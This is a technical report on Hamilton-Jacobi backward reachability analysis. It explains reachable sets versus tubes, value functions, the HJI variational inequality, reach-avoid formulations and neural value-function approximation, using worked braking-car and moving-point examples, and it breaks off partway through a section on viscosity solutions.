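# Hamilton-Jacobi backward reachable tubes and neural approximations of their value functions

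## What backward reachability asks

Backward reachability analysis is a technique in control theory for finding the states from which a moving system will, or can, end up in a given set of states. The set often consists of failures such as collisions, and the engineer works backwards in time from it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the branch that stores the answer in a value function, whose sign at each state indicates whether the system can still avoid the set. This function solves a partial differential equation with roots in the theory of pursuit games. The method handles nonlinear motion and worst-case disturbances, but the computation it needs on a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system. Engineers have applied it to air traffic, quadrotors and cars, and researchers now often approximate the value function with neural networks when a grid would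 be too large.

### A car that can no longer stop

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how the system will move. For a car heading towards a stationary obstacle, the state consists of the gap r in metres and the speed v in metres per second. The control u is the input the designer chooses, here the acceleration from the brakes. The disturbance d covers the inputs the designer cannot choose but can bound, such as a slope or a wet road. The dynamics are given by the equation x' = f(x, u, d), where x' is the rate of change of the state. For the car, r' = −v and v' = u + d until it stops.

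Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) work through a version of this car with no disturbance and a braking limit of 10 m/s² in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The car needs v²/20 metres to stop from speed v, so at 20 m/s it needs 20 metres. If it has only 15 metres of road left at that speed, it has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle gives the more extreme example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall, which he calls "doomed". With the same braking limit, that vehicle would need almost 39 metres to stop. His region of inevitable collision contains every state from which a crash is unavoidable, and it grows with the square of the speed although the obstacle stays the same size.

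Now suppose the road can reduce braking by up to 2 m/s², so that d lies between 0 and 2. In the worst case the car slows at only 8 m/s² and needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s. At that speed, a car 22 metres from the obstacle is safe if d is always 0, but unsafe if the analysis must allow for values up to 2. The result does not depend on how likely those values are. The disturbance can also be another driver. *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* (2021) treats the behaviour of the vehicle in front as d, with a state made up of the relative distance, the relative speed and the follower's own speed.

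This treatment is robust, but it lets an uncertain parameter jump from one instant to the next. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) point out in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* that this may be too pessimistic for a constant quantity, such as a vehicle's mass. They also assume that f is bounded and that a small change in the state changes f at most proportionally, so a starting state and a choice of inputs produce exactly one trajectory.

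### The target set and the target function

The analysis works backwards from a set of states called the target set. The target function l describes this set, with l(x) ≤ 0 for states inside it and l(x) > 0 for states outside. For the braking car, l is the gap r.

The usual choice for l is a signed distance, meaning the distance to the edge of the set with a minus sign inside. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) uses one for a disc of radius 1 around the origin:

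l(x) = √(x₁² + x₂²) − 1.

The function l is −1 at the centre, 0 on the rim, and 4 at the point (3, 4). If the radius is instead 5 miles, and x₁ and x₂ give the position of one aircraft relative to another, the disc is the loss-of-separation zone that Mitchell and colleagues use for air traffic. The method also works for less convenient shapes because a signed distance is available for any target set, as Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) note in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*.

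The number l(x) describes only the present moment. The value function V(x, t) is the smallest value that l takes between the start t and the end T when the control makes that minimum as large as possible and the disturbance makes it as small as possible. For the undisturbed car, with enough time to stop, V = r − v²/20. At a gap of 15 metres and a speed of 20 m/s, l is 15 and V is −5, because the car in the model stops five metres beyond the face of the obstacle. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) subtracts the same stopping distance in its safety function, and explains that distance alone is not enough because limited braking cannot keep the state out of the danger zone if it reaches the edge with speed left over.

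The result also depends on the length of the horizon, because "safe" in a finite-horizon calculation means safe until T. For example, with a gap of 18 metres at 20 m/s and one second left before T, a fully braking car covers 15 metres, so V is 3 and the state counts as safe. With two seconds or more left, the car covers 20 metres, so V is −2 and the state counts as unsafe.

### One trajectory or all of them

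The ordinary way to check a system is to simulate it from a chosen starting state with chosen inputs and see whether the trajectory enters the target. Each run checks one trajectory. Mitchell, in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, observes that simulation is the typical way to disprove safety, since one bad run suffices, whereas a proof has to account for all possible trajectories and there are infinitely many starting states. More runs would still leave trajectories unchecked. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) reports that about 80% of 50,176 uniformly sampled starting states met the specification in a braking task where both a collision and an early stop count as failures. A sample of that size gives a good estimate of the fraction but doesn't establish whether the states between the samples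 meet the specification. Industry relies on sampling anyway because it scales, as Akinwande, Katz and colleagues acknowledge in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026).

Reachability methods compute with sets of states, either forward or backward. Forward analysis starts from the initial states and follows every trajectory onwards. Backward analysis starts from the target and finds the states that lead to it. Mitchell shows that both correctly determine whether a system is safe if it has no inputs or if all its inputs are adversarial. That guarantee can fail when one input is chosen to keep the system safe.

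His example is a point in the plane that moves to the right at speed 1 and can steer up or down at speeds up to 1. Put an obstacle at 5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 7, |x₂| ≤ 4. The states in front of the obstacle that cannot avoid hitting it form a triangle with its tip at (1, 0). Let the initial states fill the rectangle 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, |x₂| ≤ 2. The triangle overlaps the rectangle, so the backward calculation correctly finds that some starts are doomed. The forward calculation collects the points that, whatever the steering signal, some trajectory from the rectangle reaches. These also form a triangle, but its tip is at (4, 0), short of the obstacle, so the forward calculation wrongly finds the system safe. With a taller set of initial states and a smaller obstacle, it raises a false alarm instead. The forward calculation goes wrong because it fixes the steering signal before choosing a start, whereas a driver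 knows where the car is and steers accordingly.

Backward analysis can also be less conservative in practice. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that passes above or below an obstacle depending on where it starts. A forward method that encloses all the robot's possible positions in one convex shape must include the space between the two routes, where the obstacle is, so it cannot certify the robot as safe even though it never collides. The backward sets from the obstacle do not intersect the starting region, so a backward method can certify it.

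Mitchell finds that backward constructions are more prone to numerical instability than forward ones, especially in systems whose trajectories converge over time. Those trajectories diverge when computed backward in time, so small errors grow.

### Failures, goals and the error that matters

The computed set contains the states to avoid if the target is a failure, or the states to start from if the target is a goal, such as a docking station. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) allows both readings of the target set, and the mathematics is nearly the same for both. With a failure target, the control acts to keep l large and the disturbance acts to make it small. Bansal and colleagues explain that the two exchange roles when the target is a goal.

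An exact answer is rarely available, so it matters whether an approximation is too large or too small. An over-approximation contains the whole true set and possibly other states, while an under-approximation contains only states in the true set and may miss some. Suppose an analyst assumes the undisturbed car can brake at 11 m/s² when it can only brake at 10. The computed stopping distance from 20 m/s is then about 18 metres instead of 20, so the computed unsafe set is too small, and a car 19 metres from the obstacle passes the check and crashes. If the analyst assumes 8 m/s², the computed distance is 25 metres. This rules out some safe states between 20 and 25 metres from the obstacle, which reduces performance but causes no crash.

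The dangerous error is therefore under-approximation for failure targets and over-approximation for goals. With a goal, a robot may set out from a wrongly included state and never arrive. Akinwande and colleagues therefore compute both the states that *may* reach a failure and the states that *must* reach a goal, once the controller is fixed and only disturbances remain.

Many Hamilton-Jacobi solvers guarantee neither an overapproximation nor an underapproximation of the unsafe set. Mitchell and colleagues designed theirs to be as accurate as possible and warn that its error can have either sign. Even a very accurate computed set can therefore omit a few unsafe states near the boundary.

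### Two jobs for a neural network

Neural networks can have two quite different roles in backward reachability, and the literature on one is easy to mistake for the literature on the other.

A neural network can be part of the system under study, acting as its controller. In the emergency braking system of *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, a learned controller takes an image of the road and outputs a braking command between 0 and 1. After training, the network determines the input u, so the question is where this particular network will take the car. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) therefore uses the term "backprojection set" for the states from which the network's own policy leads to the target, as distinct from the states from which *some* admissible input does.

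These can differ widely for the braking car. At 20 m/s, some input leads to a crash from any gap, given enough time, because the driver can choose not to brake. Under full braking, the car crashes only from gaps of up to 20 metres. If a network brakes half as hard as it could, the car crashes from gaps of up to 40 metres. A car at 30 metres is therefore safe in the Hamilton-Jacobi sense, because some control would prevent the crash, but it crashes under this network. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the car and its brakes stayed the same while the policy network improved. The car still drove into violations after 50 training steps but largely avoided them after 10,000, and the region the policy could keep safe expanded during training.

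A neural network can also approximate the value function. *DeepReach* (2020) is the best-known method of this kind. *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023) describes it as using a deep network to approximate V instead of solving for V numerically on a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about five state variables. The idea predates DeepReach. Bansal and colleagues had already reviewed neural approximations that took less memory than a grid for systems with two and three variables. In this role, the network does not control the brakes. If it returns +1 for a state whose true value is −1, it wrongly labels the state safe, but the car could not have avoided failure from that state anyway.

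An engineer can derive a controller from a learned value function by choosing, at each moment, the input that raises V fastest. Errors in the learned function then carry over to the controller's choice of input.

### Signs, clocks and open questions

Papers differ in their sign conventions and in the direction time runs. In this report, a state is unsafe when V ≤ 0, the control maximizes V, and the disturbance minimizes it. Time runs from the start t to the end T, and at T the value function equals l. When the target is a goal, the control and disturbance exchange roles, and V ≤ 0 means that the system reaches the goal. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) uses the same time convention and the same roles for the control and disturbance. Other papers do not, including the newest overview of the field, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026).

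| Source | A state is unsafe when | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | the value is ≤ 0 | from a negative t up to 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | the value is < 0 | from 0 up to t, the length of the horizon |
| Yang and colleagues | the value is > 0 | in steps from the present, without an end |

It is easy to swap the maximum and minimum by mistake. CMU Intent Lab's *FAQs* give the rule for choosing inputs as a maximum over the control and a minimum over the disturbance, but reverse them in a worked example with two vehicles. A programmer who combined the reversed rule with the convention that V ≤ 0 marks collisions would get a controller that steers towards the other vehicle.

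The first questions are what exactly it means for a state to lead to the target and which equation V satisfies. The next is how to solve that equation for more than a handful of variables. According to Wang and colleagues, the choice of method depends largely on the number of variables and on whether a formula for the dynamics exists. If a neural network approximates the solution, we also need to know what we can prove, or at least bound by sampling, about the states it classifies as safe. The last question is how much of this still applies to a car whose braking network is already fixed.

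## Backward reachable sets and backward reachable tubes

A *backward reachable set* contains the states from which the system is in the target set at exactly the end of the time horizon, while a *backward reachable tube* contains those from which it enters the target set at some time within the horizon. The difference matters when defining unsafe states, because a car that can no longer avoid an obstacle may hit it after one second or after three, depending on how hard the driver brakes.

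Bansal and colleagues explain that safety analysis normally needs the tube, because a collision halfway through the horizon counts even if the vehicles have separated again by the end. The exact-time set suits tasks that require reaching a target at an exact time, such as bringing a drone to a given point on an aerial route.

The names vary between papers. Older papers often use "set" for what researchers now call a tube. The "backward reachable set" that Mitchell and colleagues defined in 2005, for example, is a tube. In *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*, Mitchell (2020) welcomes the growing use of "tube" because it partly resolves the confusion. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023) use the terms "time-point" and "time-interval" backward reachable sets.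 They also include the order of the quantifiers in the name, because earlier authors had used "minimal" and "maximal" with conflicting definitions.

### The definitions for a failure target

Write L for the set of failure states, x for the starting state at time t, and x(s) for the state at a later time s. A control signal u(·) specifies the control at every moment from t to T. A disturbance strategy δ is a rule that answers each control signal with a disturbance signal, without looking ahead. The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". A starting state x belongs to

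- the backward reachable set if ∃δ ∀u(·): x(T) ∈ L,
- the backward reachable tube if ∃δ ∀u(·) ∃s ∈ [t, T]: x(s) ∈ L.

A state is in the backward reachable set if some disturbance strategy drives the system into the target set at time T, whatever the control signal. It is in the tube if some strategy does so at any time up to T, and that time may differ from one control signal to the next.

A point moving on a line shows how much this matters. Its dynamics are x' = u, where the control chooses any speed u between 1 and 2, so the point always moves right. There is no disturbance, the failure set is the interval [0, 1], and the horizon is 3 seconds.

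After s seconds, a point that started at x can be anywhere from x + s to x + 2s. It is certain to be in the target at that moment only if this whole range lies inside [0, 1], which requires x ≥ −s and x ≤ 1 − 2s. The exact-time set for s seconds is therefore [−s, 1 − 2s]. This interval shrinks to the single point −1 at s = 1 and is empty after that, so an analyst who computed only the set for the full horizon of 3 seconds would conclude that no state is unsafe.

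The tube is [−3, 1]. Starts between 0 and 1 are already in the target. Every start from −3 to 0 leads into the target, because the point covers 3 units in 3 seconds even at its lowest speed and cannot jump over the target. From any start to the left of −3, the control u = 1 leaves the point short of the target when the horizon ends.

### Why the union of the sets can be too small

The union of the exact-time sets for every duration up to 3 seconds can be smaller than the tube. In the example, the union is [−1, 1], which leaves out every unsafe state from −3 up to −1.

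With u = 1, a point that starts at −2 is in the target from 2 to 3 seconds after the start. With u = 2, it is in the target from 1 to 1.5 seconds. Both controls lead to failure, but the two intervals don't overlap. The state −2 is therefore in the tube but in none of the exact-time sets.

Suppose x is in the exact-time set for some time s. Then there is a disturbance strategy under which every control signal puts the system in L at s. Under that strategy, every control signal puts the system in L at some time, so x is also in the tube. The union of the exact-time sets therefore always lies inside the tube. The converse fails because the order of the quantifiers differs. The tube allows a different time for each control signal, whereas the union requires one time that works for all of them.

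Mitchell proves that the gap between the tube and the union of the exact-time sets can be unlimited, using the example of a point that moves left towards the target [−1, 0] at a controlled speed between 1 and 3. The union of the exact-time sets never extends beyond 1/2, while the tube for a horizon of t seconds is [−1, t], which grows with the horizon. If the point starts between 1 and 2, its starting state is in none of the exact-time sets, yet every control drives it into the target within 2 seconds. Mitchell concludes that only the tube can be used to determine whether the control can keep the system safe. A safe control signal exists for every initial state exactly when the tube contains none of the initial states.

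The union and the tube coincide in two common situations. In the first, every input is chosen to drive the state into the target, so all the quantifiers are "there exists" and their order doesn't matter. This happens in the example when an adversary chooses the speed. In the second, no input is free, so each starting state has only one trajectory and the time can't depend on any choice of input. This happens in the example when the speed is fixed at 1.5.

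| Who chooses the speed | In [0, 1] at exactly 3 seconds | Union of the exact-time sets | Tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| A control that avoids [0, 1] | empty | [−1, 1] | [−3, 1] |
| Nobody: the speed is always 1.5 | [−4.5, −3.5] | [−4.5, 1] | [−4.5, 1] |
| An input that seeks [0, 1] | [−6, −2] | [−6, 1] | [−6, 1] |

### Goal targets and reach-avoid tubes

When the target is a goal G, the control and the disturbance exchange roles, and the quantifiers change accordingly. A starting state x belongs to

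- the backward reachable set if ∀δ ∃u(·): x(T) ∈ G,
- the backward reachable tube if ∀δ ∃u(·) ∃s ∈ [t, T]: x(s) ∈ G.

Without a disturbance, only "there exists" remains, so the last row of the table applies. With a disturbance, as Wetzlinger and Althoff point out, the union may again be smaller than the tube. Suppose a boat drifts towards a harbour at [0, 1], and the current sets its speed anywhere between 1 and 2. From −2 the boat is certain to reach the harbour within 3 seconds, but there is no single moment at which it is certain to be there. As in the first row, the union is [−1, 1] and the tube is [−3, 1]. If the harbour is a goal, leaving out the states between −3 and −1 is harmless, because every state in the union is still certain to reach it.

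Many tasks combine a goal with a failure set. The *reach-avoid tube* contains the states from which the system can reach G within the horizon without entering L first:

∀δ ∃u(·) ∃s ∈ [t, T]: x(s) ∈ G, and x(r) ∉ L for every r from t to s.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) covers both this problem and the exact-time version, in which the system must be in G at T and stay out of L for the whole horizon. The paper applies this work to an aircraft that must pass through a "target window", a region of airspace with a time slot, while avoiding another aircraft and coping with wind.

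Suppose the moving point must now reach [0, 1] without entering the forbidden zone strictly between −2.5 and −2. The reach-avoid tube is [−2, 1]. It excludes both the forbidden zone and the part of the goal tube [−6, 1] to the left of the zone, because a point that starts on the left has to cross the zone to reach [0, 1].

Deleting every state from which the system eventually fails would also be wrong, because the definition places no condition on what happens after the system reaches the goal. If we move the forbidden zone to the other side of the goal, between 2 and 3, a point starting at −0.5 enters the zone within 3 seconds whatever the control does. But it passes through the goal first, so −0.5 is in the reach-avoid tube. A designer who needs the system to remain safe afterwards must choose a goal where it can stop, or add another requirement.

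*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) lists five standard tasks: being in a set at the final time, reaching a target, avoiding a set, and the two reach-avoid problems just described. The reach-avoid tube does not cover all the others as special cases. Pure avoidance, for instance, has no goal that ends the task when reached. The paper defines a generalized task that covers all five. The system succeeds if it reaches a target by the final time or is in a separate terminal set at the final time, as long as it respects the constraint until then. Removing the target and accepting any allowed state at the end gives pure avoidance. The paper uses "tube" for a region of space that changes with time, such as a moving obstacle, and not for the set of starting states.

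### The tube of a fixed policy

A policy is a rule that fixes the control, for example as a function of the current state. In the table, the policy u = 1.5 has the failure tube [−4.5, 1], which contains the optimal-control tube [−3, 1]. The same containment holds for every policy, because a disturbance strategy that forces the system into the target under every control signal also does so under the signal the policy produces. From the extra states, here [−4.5, −3), this policy fails although a better control would have kept the system out of the target. For a goal target, the optimal-control tube contains the policy's tube instead, since a policy cannot reach the goal from a state where no control can.

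A policy's failure tube is therefore a conservative estimate of the optimal tube. The optimal tube, however, may leave out many of the states from which a particular policy fails, as it does for the car whose network brakes at half strength.

Wetzlinger and Althoff use this containment in an algorithm for linear systems. They write the failure tube as the intersection of the tubes for every individual control signal. Computing infinitely many tubes is impossible, but the intersection of any finite number still contains the true tube, so stopping early never discards an unsafe state. Their method first computes the tube for the control signal at the centre of the allowed range, then uses other signals to remove parts of it. In the example, the central signal is u = 1.5, with the tube [−4.5, 1]. Adding u = 2 removes nothing, because its tube is [−6, 1], while adding u = 1 gives the exact answer.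 The accuracy therefore depends on picking useful signals, which they do with a heuristic. The computational effort grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, and they report that the method can handle systems with well over a hundred of them.

If there is no disturbance, a fixed policy also makes the value function easy to evaluate at a single state. Nobody is left to maximize or minimize anything, so the value is simply

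V^π(x, t) = the smallest l(x(s)) for s from t to T,

where π is the policy and x(s) is the trajectory it produces. One *rollout*, meaning one simulated trajectory from x, is enough to find this number, apart from the numerical error of the simulation.

For the interval [0, 1], the signed distance is l(x) = |x − ½| − ½. A rollout from −5 with u = 1.5 ends at −0.5 after 3 seconds, where l is 0.5. Since l was larger at every earlier moment, the value is 0.5 and the state is safe under this policy. A rollout from −4 ends at 0.5, the middle of the target, and the value is −0.5. The optimal control from −4 is u = 1, which ends at −1, so the optimal value at −4 is 1. The optimal value is never lower than the policy's value, so the optimal tube is contained in the policy's tube.

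This shortcut fails when there is a disturbance. Suppose the speed is 1.5 + d, with d between −0.5 and 0.5. A rollout from −5 with d = 0 again gives 0.5, but with d = 0.5 the point travels at speed 2 and crosses the target, so the true value is −0.5. A single rollout therefore gives only an upper bound on the value, which is exact only if the simulation uses the worst disturbance.

### What the control and the disturbance know

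The definitions above let the disturbance respond to the control through a strategy. This is one of several *information patterns*, which specify what each side knows when it acts. Mitchell and colleagues compare four of them.

Under an open-loop pattern, the controller and the disturbance both choose their entire signals in advance, which is a poor model of a controller that measures the state and reacts. For example, let x' = u + d, where the control u and the disturbance d each stay between −1 and 1, and let the controller's goal be to end in [−1, 1] after 3 seconds. A controller that reacts can succeed from every start in [−1, 1] by pushing back towards 0 whenever the disturbance pushes away. If it has to commit in advance, it cannot guarantee success from any start, because the unknown disturbance can shift the final position by up to 3 units either way.

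Under state feedback, which most real controllers use, the current control and disturbance inputs each depend only on the current state. A *nonanticipative strategy* gives the disturbance a slight advantage by letting its input also depend on the control's current input, but not on later ones. Formally, if two control signals agree up to time s, the disturbance's responses to them must also agree up to time s. An anticipative strategy would drop this restriction and let the disturbance depend on the control's whole future signal, which no real opponent could see.

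The control player still has enough information to use state feedback against a nonanticipative strategy. The disturbance player declares its strategy first, so the control player can work out the disturbance's response to any input and follow the state as it evolves.

Bansal and colleagues explain why it is reasonable to give the disturbance the advantage of reacting to the control, even though a gust of wind does not. Among all the disturbances that could occur, one will happen to be the worst for the control the system has chosen, and a guarantee against every possible disturbance has to cover that one.

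The advantage has no effect when the dynamics are separable, meaning that f is the sum of a term without inputs, a term with only the control and a term with only the disturbance. Each side's best input then does not depend on the other's current input, and Mitchell notes in the benchmark paper that nonanticipative strategies are equivalent to state feedback in this case. The braking car with v' = u + d and the benchmark's pursuit game of two vehicles are both separable.

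The order in which the control u and the disturbance d are chosen matters when they interact. For example, suppose x' = u·d, where each input is −1 or 1, and the failure set is x ≤ 0. If d can depend on the current value of u, it takes the opposite sign and x falls at speed 1, so the tube for 3 seconds contains every state up to 3. If u can depend on the current value of d, it takes the same sign and x rises, so the tube is only the failure set. Under state feedback, neither input can depend on the other's current value.

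Mitchell and colleagues give the advantage to the disturbance for two reasons. First, nonanticipative strategies lead directly to a partial differential equation, whereas state feedback is hard to turn into one. Second, this information pattern cannot make the unsafe set too small. The value under nonanticipative strategies is never higher than the value under state feedback, so every state that is unsafe under state feedback also lies in the tube for nonanticipative strategies. CMU Intent Lab describes the resulting unsafe set as slightly more conservative.

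Whether the computed set errs on the safe side depends on which player has the informational advantage. Margellos and Lygeros give the nonanticipative strategy to the control, which is trying to reach the goal. This choice doesn't affect the set when the dynamics are separable, but when the inputs interact, the set can include states from which an ordinary feedback controller would not reach the goal.

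A value of exactly zero does not always mean that some single strategy brings the system into the target, because the value is a limit over all strategies. The basic result of Hirsch and colleagues therefore covers only values strictly above or below zero. Mitchell reports that André Platzer discovered a circular step in the 2005 proof linking the tube to the value function. The version in Mitchell's 2002 doctoral thesis avoids the problem by making a slightly weaker claim, with a strict inequality.

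## The value function and its equation

Whether a state lies in the tube is a yes-or-no question, which calculus cannot handle directly. The usual remedy, which Bansal and colleagues call the level set approach, is to compute a number for each state whose sign gives the answer. That number is the value function introduced earlier. In symbols, for a failure target, it is

V(x, t) = inf_δ sup_u(·) min_s l(x(s)), with s running from t to T.

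If l is a signed distance, its minimum over s gives the trajectory's closest approach to the failure set or, if the trajectory enters the set, its greatest depth inside. The symbols sup and inf stand for a maximum and a minimum that the players may approach without reaching.

A trajectory enters the failure set exactly when the smallest value of l along it is zero or less. If V is negative at a state, some disturbance strategy forces the system into the failure set under every control signal, and if V is positive, for every disturbance strategy some control signal keeps the system out. The tube is the set where V ≤ 0, with the caution already noted about states where V is exactly zero.

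One could also compute the time to failure. For the undisturbed braking car at 20 m/s, a gap slightly under 20 metres leads to a crash after almost 2 seconds, while a gap slightly over 20 metres never does. The time to failure therefore jumps from 2 seconds to infinity at the boundary of the tube, whereas V passes smoothly through zero. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such jumps often occur on the boundary and make the time to failure hard to compute accurately. It is also infinite for every safe state, so it gives no guidance on steering a system that is still safe.

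### From a short step to an equation

The derivation starts with dynamic programming, which splits the remaining time into a short step of length Δ and everything after it. The smallest l from now on is either the smallest l during the step or the smallest l afterwards, whichever is lower:

V(x, t) = inf_δ sup_u(·) min{ smallest l during the step, V(x(t + Δ), t + Δ) }.

If the step is short, the state moves to about x + Δ·f(x, u, d). The gradient ∇V lists how fast V changes with each state variable, and ∇V·f multiplies each of these rates by the speed of that variable and adds up the results. A first-order Taylor expansion then gives

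V(x(t + Δ), t + Δ) ≈ V + Δ·(∂V/∂t + ∇V·f(x, u, d)).

Only the term ∇V·f depends on the inputs, so optimal play during the step comes down to this term. Its value is the Hamiltonian:

H(x, ∇V) = max_u min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d).

The minimum over d is inside the maximum over u because the disturbance can respond to the current control input. For other problems, Bansal and colleagues give the rule of thumb that an input takes the minimum if it appears with "there exists" in the definition of the set, and the maximum if it appears with "for all".

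During a very short step, l barely changes, so V ≈ min{l, V + Δ·(∂V/∂t + H)}. Subtracting V from both sides leaves 0 ≈ min{l − V, Δ·(∂V/∂t + H)}. The minimum of two numbers is zero when neither is negative and at least one is zero, so the positive factor Δ makes no difference and can go. As Δ shrinks to zero, the result is

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality. It includes the name of Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games, because the problem has an opponent. "Variational inequality" refers to the added constraint that V cannot exceed l.

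At states where V is below l, an optimal trajectory reaches its lowest value of l at a later time. There ∂V/∂t + H = 0, so V stays constant along the trajectory. At states where V = l, the current value of l is the lowest that an optimal trajectory will reach.

Both cases occur for the point that moves right at a controlled speed between 1 and 2 and must avoid [0, 1]. The target function is l(x) = |x − ½| − ½. Let τ = T − t be the time left. A point that starts left of the target does best at speed 1, and one past the middle is already leaving.

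| Start x | V | ∂V/∂t | H | l − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ ½ − τ | −x − τ | 1 | −1 | τ |
| ½ − τ ≤ x ≤ ½ | −½ | 0 | 0 | ½ − x |
| x ≥ ½ | x − 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In every row, the smaller of ∂V/∂t + H and l − V is zero. The value V is at most zero from −τ to 1, so for τ = 3 seconds the tube is [−3, 1], as found earlier.

Dynamic programming also allows a calculation to stop at an intermediate time and restart from there, with the value function at that time as the new terminal function. Hirsch and colleagues use this for a patient who receives two drugs in three two-hour infusions over ten hours. The dynamics change abruptly whenever an infusion starts or stops, so they solve the equation backwards one interval at a time, using each result as the terminal function for the preceding interval.

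### The exact-time set and the freezing argument

Without the term l − V, the equation becomes ∂V/∂t + H = 0, again with V(x, T) = l(x). Its solution is the value of l at the final moment under optimal play, so the exact-time set consists of the states where the solution is zero or less. For the moving point with 3 seconds left, the solution is lowest at the position −4. From there, the point ends at −1 if it moves at speed 1 and at 2 if it moves at speed 2, both one unit outside the target. The lowest value is therefore 1, so the exact-time set is empty, as found earlier.

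Solving this simpler equation and then taking the minimum over time gives only the union of the exact-time sets, which misses unsafe states such as −2. Mitchell and colleagues report that an earlier formulation, which minimized in a separate step after the main calculation, was more efficient but unsound for some nonconvex problems.

Their own theorem from 2005 uses a different form of the equation:

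∂V/∂t + min{0, H(x, ∇V)} = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

The proof changes the problem from whether the system ever enters the target to whether it is in the target at the end, for which a theory of differential games already existed. Mitchell and colleagues give the disturbance an extra input between 0 and 1, the freezing input, which multiplies the dynamics, so the system moves normally at 1 and stops at 0. The outcome of the game depends only on the final value of l.

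If the system starts in the tube, the disturbance can force it into the target and freeze it there until T. This strategy needs no knowledge of the future, because the disturbance freezes the system only once the system has arrived. If the system starts outside the tube, the control can still keep it out of the target, because a slowed or frozen trajectory passes only through states that the ordinary trajectory also visits.

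The term min{0, H} also comes from the freezing input. This input multiplies ∇V·f, and the disturbance chooses it to minimize the product. If the best rate H is positive, the minimizing input is 0 and the product is 0. If H is negative, the input is 1 and the product is H.

In this form, ∂V/∂t is never negative, so as the time left increases, V cannot rise and the tube cannot shrink. Both forms give the same V when the target and the dynamics do not change with time. If an obstacle moves, freezing the system does not freeze the obstacle, so the freezing argument no longer holds. The form with l − V still works if l(x, t) replaces l(x).

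### Reaching a goal while avoiding failure

In a reach-avoid problem, the control minimizes and the disturbance maximizes. Let l(x) ≤ 0 describe the goal and g(x) > 0 the forbidden set. The score of a trajectory is

min_s max{ l(x(s)), largest g from t to s }.

For a given s, the maximum is zero or less only if the system is in the goal at s and has stayed out of the forbidden set until then. Suppose the moving point from before now has [0, 1] as its goal and a forbidden zone between −2.5 and −2. A point starting at −3 can reach the middle of the goal, where l is −0.5, but it must cross the zone, where a signed distance g rises to 0.25. The value at −3 is therefore 0.25, which means the point can't reach the goal safely. The value at −1 is −0.5, because a point starting there can reach the middle of the goal without crossing the zone.

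Earlier methods ruled out trajectories that violated the constraint, which generally makes the value function discontinuous. Taking the maximum with g keeps it continuous. Margellos and Lygeros derive the equation by assigning the freezing input to the control, so that the trajectory can stop in the goal. The result is max{g − V, ∂V/∂t + min{0, H}} = 0.

Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, do without the freezing input:

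max{ g − V, min{ l − V, ∂V/∂t + H } } = 0, with V(x, T) = max{l, g} and H = min_u max_d ∇V·f.

This form keeps V between g and the larger of l and g. It also covers goals, obstacles and dynamics that change with time. An earlier method handled these by treating time as another state variable, which requires much more computation on a grid. Fisac and colleagues avoid the extra variable, so a moving obstacle takes no more computation than a fixed one.

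By August 2026, one equation covered all five standard finite-horizon tasks. Hirsch and colleagues show that it is the equation of Fisac and colleagues with a more general terminal condition. If a task has no goal or no constraint, the corresponding function becomes infinite and its term drops out. Hirsch and colleagues also prove that every sufficiently regular solution of the equation is the value function of some instance of their generalized task. Their assumptions are weaker than those used in 2005, since the speed may grow in proportion to the size of the state and the functions representing the sets need only be continuous. The results cover only finite horizons and do not reduce the computation that high-dimensional problems require.

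When a task can be completed in either of two ways, computing a value function for each and taking the better one can give the wrong answer. Hirsch and colleagues give the example x' = u + d, with u between 0 and 1 and d between −1 and 1. The control succeeds if the state enters the interval from −1 to 1 within 4 seconds, or if it is below 1 at the end. Starting from −2, the disturbance can prevent an entry with d = −1, or push the state above 1 with d = 1. It cannot do both, because a state that ends above 1 must have crossed the interval. The control can therefore always complete the combined task from −2, even though it cannot guarantee either condition alone.

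### Kinks and viscosity solutions

The derivation assumed that V has a gradient everywhere, but in the moving-point example the slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½. Such kinks are common, and Mitchell and colleagues note that they can form even when the target function and the dynamics are smooth. The equation therefore needs a definition of a solution that covers states where ∇V does not exist.

Ignoring those states does not work, as a simple equation in one variable shows:

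|φ'(x)| = 1 for x between −1 and 1, with φ(−1) = φ(1) = 0.

No differentiable function satisfies the equation everywhere, because a differentiable function that is 0 at both ends must have slope 0 somewhere in between. If we allow kinks, φ(x) = 1 − |x| satisfies the equation except at x = 0. This function is the distance to the nearer end, or the time needed to leave the interval at speed 1.

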